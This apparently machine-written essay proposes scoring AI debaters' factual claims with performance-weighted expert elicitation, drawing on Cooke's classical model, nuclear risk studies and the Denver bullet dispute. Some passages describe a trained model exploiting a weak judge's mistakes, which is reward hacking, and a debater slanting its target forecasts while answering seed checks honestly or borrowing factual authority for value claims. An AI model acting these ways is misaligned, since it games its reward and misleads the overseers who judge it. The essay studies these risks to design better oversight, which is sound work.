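# Scoring AI Debaters' Factual Claims with Performance-Weighted Expert Elicitation

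## What expert elicitation is and why AI debate might borrow it

Expert elicitation is a formal method for getting probabilities from people who know a field. Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and public health agencies use it when a decision depends on a number that existing data and models cannot supply. AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which side wins. The two practices developed separately, but in both, someone who lacks the knowledge has to decide how much to believe someone who claims to have it.

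Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed one solution to this problem in 1991. In his "classical model," the analyst running the study tests each expert on questions whose answers the analyst can look up, then gives more weight to the experts who do well. AI debaters could take the same kind of test.

### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see a question, each commit to an answer, and take turns making short statements before a judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so in training each system learns whatever wins. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge need not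 have thought about passports beforehand, and only has to recognise which point still stands at the end. The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and his co-authors treat whether this is true in any given setting as a question for experiment.

Later experiments are encouraging for human judges but mixed for AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific developments that few laypeople know about. Human judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, so they were still wrong about four times in ten. Accuracy did not improve under consultancy, where a single system argues for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 gained about five points from debate, while Claude Sonnet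 4 seems to have lost about six.

Debate can also serve as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it had no opponent, but the judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic argued against the model.

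### Claims the judge cannot check

The judge in the first debate experiment was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, chosen by the debaters. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Every pixel the debaters revealed was real, even if they chose it to mislead. Irving and colleagues saw that this mattered, because two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

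A good deal of policy argument is about facts that nobody can check yet. Suppose a city council is considering a ban on private cars in the centre. Debater A supports the ban and says shops will lose almost nothing. Debater B opposes it and says shops will lose an eighth of their takings. Both cite other cities and sound certain. The judge has no figures of its own, and next year's takings do not exist yet.

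A debater's stated confidence is a poor guide for the judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten language models debated policy motions and privately stated their chance of winning after each speech. The average rose from 72.9% at the start to 83.3% by the last round, and in 61.7% of the debates both sides put their chance at 75% or more. The models are old and were estimating their chance of winning, so the finding bears only indirectly on factual claims. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) is more relevant because its AI agents stated their confidence in each answer. After debating, they were right about 58% of the time when they stated 90% or more, compared with 62.9% when they stated between 60% and 70%. A judge who relied on those stated confidences would have put the most trust in the less accurate answers.

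An opponent can make the judge less careful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of debater and judge on code and logic puzzles, where the judge could check the answer itself. Debate helped in three pairings. In the other two, the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. When a judge cannot check the answer, it has only the debaters' testimony to rely on, so it needs some way to tell which debaters are reliable.

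### Expert elicitation

Risk analysts have worked on that problem for decades. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) points out that analysts consult experts precisely when other data are missing, which makes it hard to know whether the experts are any good.

According to *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008), the method suits quantities that people cannot measure in practice but that are related to ones they can measure, such as the toxicity for humans of a substance that researchers have tested only on animals. Expert judgment is unnecessary for the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and impossible for the preferences of a god, on which there are no experts. The method also suits the takings of shops under a car ban, because no one can measure them before the ban but other cities have closed streets to cars and recorded the takings.

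The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), or NUREG-1150, estimated the risks of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants and used expert panels for quantities that data could not settle. In 1991, Cooke published the classical model, which scores experts on test questions and uses the scores to weight an average of their probability distributions. *SHELF* (Gosling, 2018) describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator leads a group of experts who share what they know and work towards a distribution they can all accept. The framework's first version appeared in 2008, and the University of Sheffield lists a software release from April 2026.

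Of these, the classical model has the most to offer a debate judge, because it does not assume that an analyst can learn much from an expert's standing. Colson and Cooke looked at 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015, in which specialists answered questions from their own fields. Fewer than a third of the individual experts gave probabilities that fitted the observed answers acceptably well.

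### The vocabulary, with everyday examples

In this literature, a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who gives a 70% chance that the plumber will come before noon is saying how sure they are. A neighbour who has seen the plumber's diary can reasonably give a different number.

Analysts usually ask experts for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of quantities such as times and prices, because one probability is not enough. Suppose a commuter thinks there is a 5% chance that tomorrow's drive will take under 20 minutes, a 50% chance that it will take under 30, and a 95% chance that it will take under 55. Then her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 20, 30 and 55 minutes.

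Calibration is how well such statements match what happens. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of her drives over many mornings should last between 20 and 55 minutes. If a third of them last longer than 55, she is overconfident. One slow morning isn't enough to show this, so any test of calibration needs a batch of questions.

Her colleague says every day that the drive will take between one minute and six hours. He is never wrong, but his forecast isn't useful because it lacks informativeness. His distribution is so spread out that it rules out almost nothing. But anyone can look informative by naming a narrow range, so Cooke's model scores both accuracy and informativeness.

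Suppose a car owner wants a mechanic's estimate for a repair. The cost of that repair is the target question, which she can't yet answer. She has the bills for her last ten repairs, so she could describe those jobs to the mechanic, ask him for a cost range for each, and compare his ranges with the bills. The costs of those past repairs are seed questions. Seed questions have to come from the mechanic's own trade. Cooke and Goossens report that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's field.

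In the car-ban debate, one target question is by what percentage the takings of shops in the centre will change in the first year of the ban. Debater A's quantiles are a fall of 10%, a fall of 2% and a rise of 6%, and Debater B's are falls of 25%, 12% and 2%. A seed question might be how takings changed in another town in the year after it closed its high street to cars, provided that the analyst has that town's survey and the debaters have not seen it.

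### The proposal

Each debater gives probabilities for the target questions, which are the factual branches of the debate, meaning the parts about what is or will be the case. It also answers a set of seed questions from the same field in the same form. The analyst scores the seed answers against the truth, and the scores determine how far the judge relies on that debater's probabilities for the target questions. The judge decides everything else, including value questions such as whether cleaner air is worth a loss to shopkeepers, because no seed question can test a debater's answer to them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) limits its argument for the safety of a debate-trained system to questions without value judgements.

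The word "govern" hides a choice, because a score can do three quite different jobs.

A debater's answers to the seed questions can determine how much weight its estimates get. In the quantiles above, debater A gives a 5% chance that takings will fall by more than 10%, and debater B gives roughly 60%. If both count equally, the pooled probability is about 32.5%. If their seed answers give A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, it is about 16%. A council that would drop the plan at a 25% risk of such a loss would therefore drop it under equal weights but keep it under the seed-based weights, even though the debaters' estimates are the same in both cases.

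Weighting one debater above the other makes most sense when the debaters are different models, but debate experiments often run both on one model, as Carro's and Kenton's teams did. Two copies of a model would presumably get similar seed scores, and so nearly equal weights, unless arguing for a side changes the probabilities they give. The judge could still use the scores to decide how much to trust the pair relative to its own prior view, but not to settle a disagreement between them.

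Besides determining how much weight the judge gives a debater's answers, a score can serve as a training reward, which changes the debater itself. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge voted eight times on each problem. The model defending its solution received the share of votes in its favour as its reward, and the critic received the rest, with deductions for faults such as exceeding a word limit. The reward did not depend on any stated probability. Adding a score for seed answers would reward the debater for both winning and accuracy, and these goals conflict when the truth favours the other side.

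The score can also be a condition for being heard. The analyst sets a minimum score, and the judge does not see the numbers of a debater that falls below it. The classical model already has such a rule, giving zero weight to any expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The rule is drastic with only two debaters, though tolerable on a panel of ten. If debaters passed only as often as the specialists in Colson and Cooke's review, and passed or failed independently, both would fail in at least four debates out of nine. Copies of one model would tend to fail together, so both would fail even more often. Silencing one debater entirely would also turn the debate into consultancy, which did not help the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study. A sensible version would remove the failing debater's numbers but let it keep arguing.

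### What researchers have tried on AI systems

Performance weighting has been tested on language models, though without debaters or a judge. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, asked seven models for probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds and pooled the models' answers to the rest. On the harder of two exams, equal weights gave 83.8% accuracy and seed-based weights gave 87.8%, about the same as the best single model. With three strong models of similar quality, the gain was smaller, about two points on the harder exam and almost nothing on the easier one. The gain was largest when the panel contained bad members. When Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics to three real models, accuracy on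 economics was 67.4% with equal weights and 88.9% with seed-based ones. They scored each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, which is simpler than Cooke's combination of calibration and information.

Researchers have also tried elicitation without debate. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used a structured procedure modelled on expert panels to have language models estimate AI agents' success rates on cybersecurity tasks. The two leading models' central estimates were good, with average errors of about five percentage points, but the ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals, but a judge would be tempted to do so. Lorenz and Fritz pooled the models' answers without performance weights.

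Two projects use track records within the debate itself, though their systems work together on a joint answer rather than compete. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, corrected each model's stated confidence using questions with known answers, showed the corrected figure to the other model, and took the more confident answer at the end. For one pair of models on a general-knowledge exam, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.3%, but the better of the two had scored 82.0% alone. In *Remember and Reweight* (2026), an agent has more influence on the others if its stance was more often right in similar past debates. This is close to performance weighting, but the record contains only right and wrong answers, with no probabilities to score.

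Research on adversarial debate has so far applied scoring rules to something other than debaters' factual claims. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) scored the judge's probabilities with a formula that rewards reporting true beliefs. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) measures how often and how confidently an AI judge accepts a persuasive false answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which one debater's only task is to assign probabilities to the other's subclaims, but the work is theoretical and involves no seed questions.

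As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have had opposing AI debaters answer seed questions and a judge weight their claims by their scores. None appears to have made a debater's seed score part of its training reward either, or required a debater to reach a minimum score before the judge sees its numbers.

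## Separating factual claims from value judgments

Anyone running such an experiment would first have to decide which of the debaters' sentences to score, because debaters do not tell the judge which of their claims are factual and which are value judgments. In the car-ban debate, debater B might say, "This ban will empty the high street, and no responsible council gambles with people's livelihoods for slightly cleaner air."

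The forecast that the high street will empty is factual, because someone can count the empty shops in two years. How much cleaner the air will be is factual too, though "slightly" also expresses an opinion on whether the improvement is worth having. The remark about livelihoods is a value judgment, because two councillors could agree on every figure for shops and air and still disagree about it. This is a good working test of whether a disagreement is about values.

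### The parts of the car-ban debate

The analyst could break the whole debate into separate questions in this way, much as the NUREG-1150 teams did with reactor accidents before asking experts for numbers. Besides shop takings, the debate depends on two other factual questions and one value judgment.

One factual branch is how far levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas from vehicle exhausts that irritates the lungs, will have fallen after a year. Because this is a quantity, debaters answer with quantiles, as they did for takings. The other branch is whether more than 12% of shops in the centre will be empty within two years, compared with 9% now. Each debater gives a single probability for this event.

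The value question is how much weight clean air should get relative to access and trade. Some people cannot easily reach the centre without a car, and some shopkeepers depend on customers who drive. Measurements can show how many people are in each group, but the judge has to decide how much their losses matter.

### The clarity test

A question passes what decision analysts call the clarity test if someone who knew every fact about the future could answer it without asking what the questioner meant. "Will more than 12% of shops be empty within two years?" fails this test. That person would have to ask where the centre ends, whether a shop counts as empty while a new tenant refits it, and whether one month above 12% is enough or the rate must be above 12% on the last day.

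These details can change the answer a lot. A forecaster might reasonably give 35% if one bad month is enough and 15% if only the last day counts. If the analyst has not said which, the score will partly measure how well the forecaster guessed what the analyst meant.

A version that passes is "More than 12% of ground-floor shop units inside the ban area will have no tenant in at least one of the council's four half-yearly surveys after the ban begins." The nitrogen dioxide question becomes "By what percentage will the average concentration at the market square monitor fall between the twelve months before the ban and the first twelve months of the ban?"

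The nitrogen dioxide question is about what will happen, which differs from what the ban will cause, because a windy year would also clean the air. An all-knowing person could perhaps say how clean the air would have been without the ban, but no analyst can observe that, so a forecast of the ban's effect can be clear and still impossible to score directly. The analyst can instead ask each debater for two forecasts, one assuming the council adopts the ban and one assuming it rejects it. The difference between them is a rough estimate of the effect. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the council will either adopt the ban or reject it.

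Most claims in a debate need more rewriting than this. The table gives three typical examples, each with a version that an analyst could score and the condition under which the forecast holds.

| Claim in the debate | Version an analyst can score | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| "The ban is safe." | Police will record fewer deaths and serious injuries from collisions in the ban area and on the ring road, taken together, than in the twelve months before the ban. | The ban runs for twelve months without a break. |
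| "Trade will suffer badly." | After inflation, the total takings of shops in the ban area will be more than 10% lower in the first year of the ban than in the year before. | The ban runs for twelve months, and no national emergency closes the shops for more than two weeks. |
| "Most residents benefit." | Twelve months in, more than half of the adults in a random sample of residents of the ban area will say that they are better off with the ban. | The ban is still in force, and at least 500 residents reply. |

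If the condition fails, the forecast is void. Otherwise, if a council dropped the ban after three months, the analyst would have to score forecasts about a policy that no longer existed.

Each of these versions loses something. Collisions are only one part of safety, and a debater worried about ambulances would want a separate claim about response times. Even then, no count of injuries can settle whether the streets are safe enough. The survey question measures only whether people say they are better off, and debater A could object that people who breathe cleaner air benefit whether they notice or not. That is a dispute about what should count as a benefit, so the judge should settle it before anyone gives a probability.

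The judge should also choose the 10% threshold in the claim about trade, because that choice is partly a judgment about how much loss is tolerable. The choice matters less when debaters give quantiles, because a judge who has a debater's whole distribution for takings can find the chance of a 5% or 15% fall as easily as a 10% one.

Elicitation manuals put this work early. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (November 2024) has ten steps. The analysts define the elicitation in step one, and the technical issues can be refined in step five. Training and a pilot follow, and the experts give their judgments only in step seven. The same order would suit a debate, because each side has a motive to argue afterwards that the question meant something else.

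### The Denver bullet dispute

In the 1970s, the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated facts from values in a bitter public argument. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) describe the case in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*.

In 1974 the Denver police department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, on the grounds that they often failed to stop a wounded person from shooting back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which was supposed to flatten on impact, making it less likely to pass through the target or ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and would cause worse injuries. A law proposed that year, the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned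 them.

Public hearings did not resolve the dispute. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them. Because everyone argued for or against particular bullets, listeners could not tell whether a speaker was making a claim about ballistics or about what a police bullet ought to do. Hammond and Adelman believed that policy makers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, and that ballistics experts were making policy judgments and doing it poorly.

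Hammond and Adelman (1976) learned from the policy makers which properties of a bullet mattered: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each property. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three properties equally and combined the weights with the ratings to select a bullet. It had more stopping effectiveness than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause serious injury or threaten bystanders. The city council and the police department accepted the new bullet, and the police put it into use.

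Giving the criteria equal weight is a value judgment, even though it sounds neutral. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so avoiding harm in effect counted for about two thirds of the total and stopping the suspect for one third. A council that cared more about its officers might have wanted different weights.

However, the weights mattered less in Denver than they would in most disputes, because the chosen bullet was better than the old one on all three properties. Any positive weights would have favoured it over the old one. If the car ban cleans the air but reduces the shops' trade, neither side of that dispute is better on both counts, and the judge will have to decide how much lost trade cleaner air is worth. Dhami and Mumpower also don't mention any test of whether the experts' ratings were accurate, so Denver is a precedent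 for dividing the work between experts and policy makers, but not for scoring the experts.

Adelman later distinguished factual and value judgments from evaluative judgments, which combine the two into a decision. An example is "The council should vote no." A debater may argue for such a judgment, but the analyst cannot score it, and the judge should reach it by combining the debaters' probabilities with its own value weights.

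### Rudner, Jeffrey and whether facts are free of values

All this assumes that an expert can report facts without making value judgments. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists, at least, cannot. He starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Even a statistician who picks a 5% significance level over a 1% level is choosing how much risk of error to run, and Rudner considers that choice ethical.

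If debater A just says that the shops will be fine, it is making the kind of value judgment Rudner described, because it has decided for the council that the remaining risk is small enough to ignore.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that step of the argument but used it to reject Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a scientist has tested a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and must say whether the batch is free of live virus. A physician wants to know before inoculating a child, and a veterinarian before inoculating a monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will fail one of them. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both the same probability and let each decide how to act on it.

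The same arithmetic works for the council. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 30% chance of vacancy above 12%, and that the ban's benefits are certain. One councillor thinks that so many empty shops would be twice as bad as the cleaner air is good. For her, the expected loss is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6 times the benefit, so the ban is worth having. Her colleague thinks the empty shops would be five times as bad. For him, the expected loss is 1.5 times the benefit, so he votes against. In general, a councillor who thinks the bad outcome is *k* times as bad as the benefit is good should support the ban only if the probability the debaters give for that outcome is below 1/*k*.

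Rudner anticipated this kind of reply. He wrote in 1953 that to determine that a hypothesis has probability *p* is to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*, and that accepting hypotheses takes value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that his view was in difficulty because it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties of this kind. He also granted that his view does not resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability. He said these problems might be fatal to his own account but could not save Rudner's.

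Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner or his critics were right. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but repairs it by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists have to report their results. She concludes that people who advise policy makers cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgments. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* holds that Rudner's defenders have failed to refute Jeffrey or to answer Isaac Levi, who argued that values are needed for deciding how to act but not for deciding what to believe.

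Rudner's counter seems weaker for a debater under test than for a scientist. A debater that states 30% commits itself to a number, but the scoring formula penalizes a bad number the same way whether the question is about poison or belt buckles. The score therefore gives the debater no reason to demand stronger evidence just because empty shops would be a disaster.

A debater's values can still affect its estimate earlier, when it chooses which cities to treat as similar to this one and how many to examine. Seed questions partly check for this. A debater that habitually inflates the probability of outcomes it considers dreadful will tend to do the same for towns where the analyst already knows the vacancy rate, which will lower its score. The check fails if the debater answers the seed questions without bias but slants its answers to the target questions.

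### Borrowed authority and selective facts

Suppose debater A has earned an excellent score on the seed questions, and in its closing speech it says that children's lungs obviously matter more than parking. The judge has just seen A's score and may well give the remark more weight because of it. But the score covers only forecasts about air and shops, and A's opinion on what matters deserves no more weight than B's. The ballistics experts in Denver ended up making policy without meaning to, and an AI debater that is trying to win has a reason to do so deliberately.

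The analyst can make it harder for a debater's factual scores to lend authority to its value judgments by showing the scores only beside the forecasts, and by asking the judge to write down its weights before it sees any scores. The judge should still hear the arguments about values before writing down those weights. A debater may rightly point out that some disabled residents cannot reach a doctor without a car, and a judge who had not thought of them should be able to change its mind. Researchers could measure how much the scores affect value judgments by giving two groups of judges the same debate, showing the scores to only one group, and comparing how heavily each weighs clean air against trade.

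Debaters also choose which facts to raise, which is a more awkward problem. Debater A will talk about nitrogen dioxide and collisions, and debater B about vacancy and deliveries. Each could be perfectly calibrated on every claim and still give the judge a one-sided view, because a calibration score covers only the questions that someone asked.

An opponent offers some protection against omissions, since B gains by raising whatever A would prefer to leave out, but much less when neither side wants to mention a fact. The US National Academies give an example from the 1970s, when comparisons of coal with nuclear power left out the option of slowing growth in energy demand. The definition of a hazard can also leave things out. Analysts who study dioxins will describe a different risk from analysts who study chlorine and the thousands of compounds that contain it. In the car-ban debate, neither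 debater has much reason to point out that a charge on the most polluting vehicles might clean the air at less cost to the shops.

Hoyningen-Huene (2023) explains in *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* that the ideal of value-free science lets non-scientific values influence the choice of topics but not the assessment of claims. The judge should therefore set the list of target questions. The debaters can propose additions, but both should have to answer every question on the list, including those that hurt their side. In Denver, too, the policy makers supplied the properties on which the experts rated the bullets.

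### Judges with strong prior beliefs

Values can also affect the judge's view of the facts. A councillor who hates traffic may find it easy to believe that the shops will survive. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 to test whether debate helps judges who come to a factual question with strong opinions.

The researchers chose 68 judges in the United States from 650 candidates, half with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset in which experts had checked each one against scientific articles. Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then argued opposite sides for three rounds with sources they could cite, and the judge could question them before answering again. In the comparison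 condition, called consultancy, an adviser argued for the right side half the time. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges gained about equally from debate, going from 64.2% to 71.1% and from 62.0% to 69.0% respectively. With the single adviser, sceptical judges improved from 59.3% to 64.3%, but mainstream judges dropped from 63.4% to 55.9%. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer ended with it only 39.5% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

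Debaters presented conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases, compared with 43% to 56% for single advisers, which suggests that an opponent brings up facts the judge would otherwise miss. Strong opinions did not seem to harm AI judges. After debate, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of claims correctly by default, and 78.5% when the researchers gave it the human judges' backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs and showed this information to the debaters.

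The human judges' confidence improved less than their accuracy might suggest. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so even after a debate the judges did only slightly better than that.

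Before the debates, the two camps were almost equally accurate, although their general views of the pandemic differed widely. This is consistent with the case for splitting an argument into narrow claims, where a judge's broader loyalties may matter less, but the study did not compare narrow claims with broad ones. It also used claims that published research could settle, unlike a forecast of shop vacancy.

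## Eliciting the probabilities: NUREG-1150, SHELF and IDEA

The way an analyst asks experts for probabilities affects their answers. An expert who hears a colleague say 30% may drift towards 30%, but without discussion she may miss a study that would have changed her mind. The nuclear risk study NUREG-1150, the Sheffield framework SHELF and a newer protocol called IDEA all use both private judgment and discussion, but they differ in the order of these steps and in how they reach a single answer from many.

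### NUREG-1150

The NUREG-1150 analysts had to do their elicitation twice. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 1991) reports that the first attempt relied mainly on in-house experts and members of the project team, and that peer reviewers strongly criticised it. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* traces the new process to criticism from two committees. In 1978 the Lewis Committee criticised the government's earlier Reactor Safety Study, which lacked a comprehensive analysis of uncertainty, and in 1987 the Kouts Committee commented on the draft of NUREG-1150.

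The problem with asking the project team is that the people who build the risk model also supply its inputs, and nobody outside the team gets a chance to disagree. Critics made the same complaint about Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy hoped to bury nuclear waste. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) note in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* that these critics faulted the department for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors, with little or no outside review.

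For the second attempt, the analysts asked laboratories, electricity companies, engineering firms and government bodies to nominate experts. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) describes the panel that dealt with events inside the reactor vessel. The analysts wanted a spread of viewpoints and no one with a stake in the findings, but they admitted that they could not meet every criterion for every expert. One of the three experts on the question described below worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which ran most of the study, and another worked at Westinghouse, which designed the reactors in question. A debate gives each debater a side to defend, so it cannot exclude interested parties.

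The experts began with half a day of training in expressing what they knew as probabilities. They learned about common errors, such as giving ranges that are too narrow or sticking too close to the first number that comes to mind. They took home a quiz of 16 practice questions and discussed the results the next morning, when most of them found that they had been overconfident. The analysts used the quiz only to teach the idea of calibration. They did not try to calibrate anyone mathematically, so a poor result had no consequences for an expert.

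Project staff then presented each issue with a suggested decomposition, which split a hard question into easier ones. They usually left out their own numbers to avoid influencing the panel, and the experts were free to split the question differently. This freedom was deliberate, because experts who reason alike tend to make the same mistakes.

The experts worked on the issues for some months, then met again to present their analyses and argue about them. Each expert then gave final numbers, normally in a session of about two hours with two interviewers. One interviewer was a specialist in probability, and the other knew the reactor problem and how the study would use the answer. They asked the expert to explain every value, and the numbers often changed as a result. One of the interviewers wrote up the reasoning, and the expert checked it. The published volume names the experts but labels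 their answers A, B and C.

Keeney and von Winterfeldt say that about 40 experts gave a total of about 1,000 probability distributions, and that peer reviewers received this second elicitation much better than the first. In a companion volume, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that the project staff still acted as their own panel on some other important issues.

### From a question about a pipe to a distribution

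One issue for this panel concerned the hot leg, the pipe that carries hot coolant from the reactor vessel to the steam generator. If a plant loses its cooling and the core melts at full pressure, gas from the core may heat the hot leg, or the smaller surge line connected to it, until one of them bursts. The burst could make the accident less severe by releasing the pressure before the molten core breaks through the vessel, so that the core is not blown into the containment building. It also protects the thin tubes of the steam generator, which would give radioactive material a direct path to the outside if they broke.

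The analysts asked how likely it was that either pipe would have a large break before the vessel failed. They wanted a distribution over that probability because the experts were unsure of the physics. An expert might think that the pipe would either always burst under these conditions or never burst, but not know which.

Expert A split the question into how hot the pipes would get and how likely they were to fail at each temperature. He thought there was a 10% chance that the hottest part would stay at or below 900 kelvins, where failure was impossible, and a 50% chance that it would reach 1,200 kelvins, where failure was certain. Between these temperatures, the chance of failure rose from 10% at 950 kelvins to 80% at 1,050. As a check, he also estimated the overall chance of failure directly, at between 67% and 75%.

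Expert B considered how long the core would take to break through the vessel, how long the pipes would stay hot enough to stretch, and how long they could stretch before bursting. B first set the temperature at which stretching mattered at 1,200 kelvins, but lowered it to 1,100 after A argued for 1,000 in the discussion. B concluded there was a 65% chance that a pipe would always burst and a 35% chance that it never would.

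Expert C relied mainly on a different computer model and looked at how much hydrogen the core would produce and how long the vessel would hold after the core slumped. He expected the hot leg to burst before the surge line, whereas Expert B expected the reverse. Their disagreement did not affect the answer, since a break in either pipe would release the pressure.

The table gives the three answers and the panel's pooled distribution. Harper and colleagues published the figures in the first two columns or the curves they come from. The average chance in the last column comes from interpolating between the published points.

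| | Belief that a break never happens | Belief that a break always happens | Average chance of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 50% | about 77% |
| Expert B | 35% | 65% | 65% |
| Expert C | about 0% | 20% | about 87% |
| Pooled | 14% | 44% | about 76% |

The analysts in effect averaged the experts' distributions point by point. For example, A gave a 20% probability that the chance of a break is no more than one half, B gave 35% and C gave 5%, for an average of 20%. The published figure is 21% because the analysts drew random samples from the three distributions in equal shares. Sampling let them keep a link between C's answer and a separate question about hydrogen.

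Harper and colleagues state that the probability of a break is approximately 99%, but that is the median of the pooled distribution. The average, about 76%, is the right single number for the chance of a break. A judge who used the median instead would think a break almost certain, when the panel as a whole left about a one in four chance that it would not happen.

A second version of the question shows how discussion can make experts' answers less independent. In this version the pumps leak early in the accident, so the pressure is lower. All three experts thought a break unlikely or impossible, but A based his answer on a single computer calculation of his own, and B had only that calculation to go on. B said he would have put the chance higher without it. Sharing the calculation probably improved B's answer, but treating A's and B's answers as independent would count the same calculation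 twice.

### Why the experts had equal weights

The analysts gave every expert the same weight because they wanted to show the whole range of uncertainty among qualified people, not find the best estimate. A lower weight for one expert would have hidden part of that range. If an expert had no answer for some version of a question and no similar answer to borrow, Harper and colleagues used the average of the other experts' answers. They did this as rarely as possible because it made the panel look more united than it was.

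Another argument for equal weights is political. Cooke and Goossens report that later joint European and American studies of nuclear accidents used equal weights so that each group with a stake would have an equal say.

Neither argument applies well to a debate. The judge has to decide what to believe about the shops, and accurately representing the disagreement between debaters A and B only restates that problem. Equal representation is also less attractive when there are only two experts and each was assigned a side, because a debater assigned an absurd position would still get half the weight.

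### What the 2024 guidance keeps and changes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 guidance, NUREG-2255, keeps most of the NUREG-1150 process. Experts still get training, break up complex questions and explain their reasoning, and they don't have to agree. The main difference is that the guidance divides the work into separate roles. Resource experts present data but give no judgments. Proponent experts, perhaps four to six of them, make the judgments and defend them. Technical integrators combine the results.

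These people meet in three workshops. At the first, they examine the data and are not supposed to offer judgments on the question. At the second, each proponent presents a judgment, the others challenge it, and the proponent may revise it. The organisers record the reasons for any change. At the third, the integrators present a combined distribution for criticism, which is meant to represent the views of the whole technical community, including people who are not at the workshop.

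In NUREG-1150, the experts gave their numbers in private sessions after a general discussion. Under the newer guidance, they defend their numbers in front of their colleagues and must be willing to have their names attached to them. Peer reviewers also follow the project from the start, when they can still correct it, whereas the critics of the first elicitation in the 1980s became involved only after it was over.

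The guidance advises interviewers to ask for extreme values before a best guess, because people who start from a best guess tend to move too little in either direction. The interviewer asks for the highest and lowest values the expert can imagine, then asks the expert to suppose that the true value turned out 10% or 15% beyond one of these limits and to explain how that could have happened. If the expert can think of a plausible explanation, the limit moves outward.

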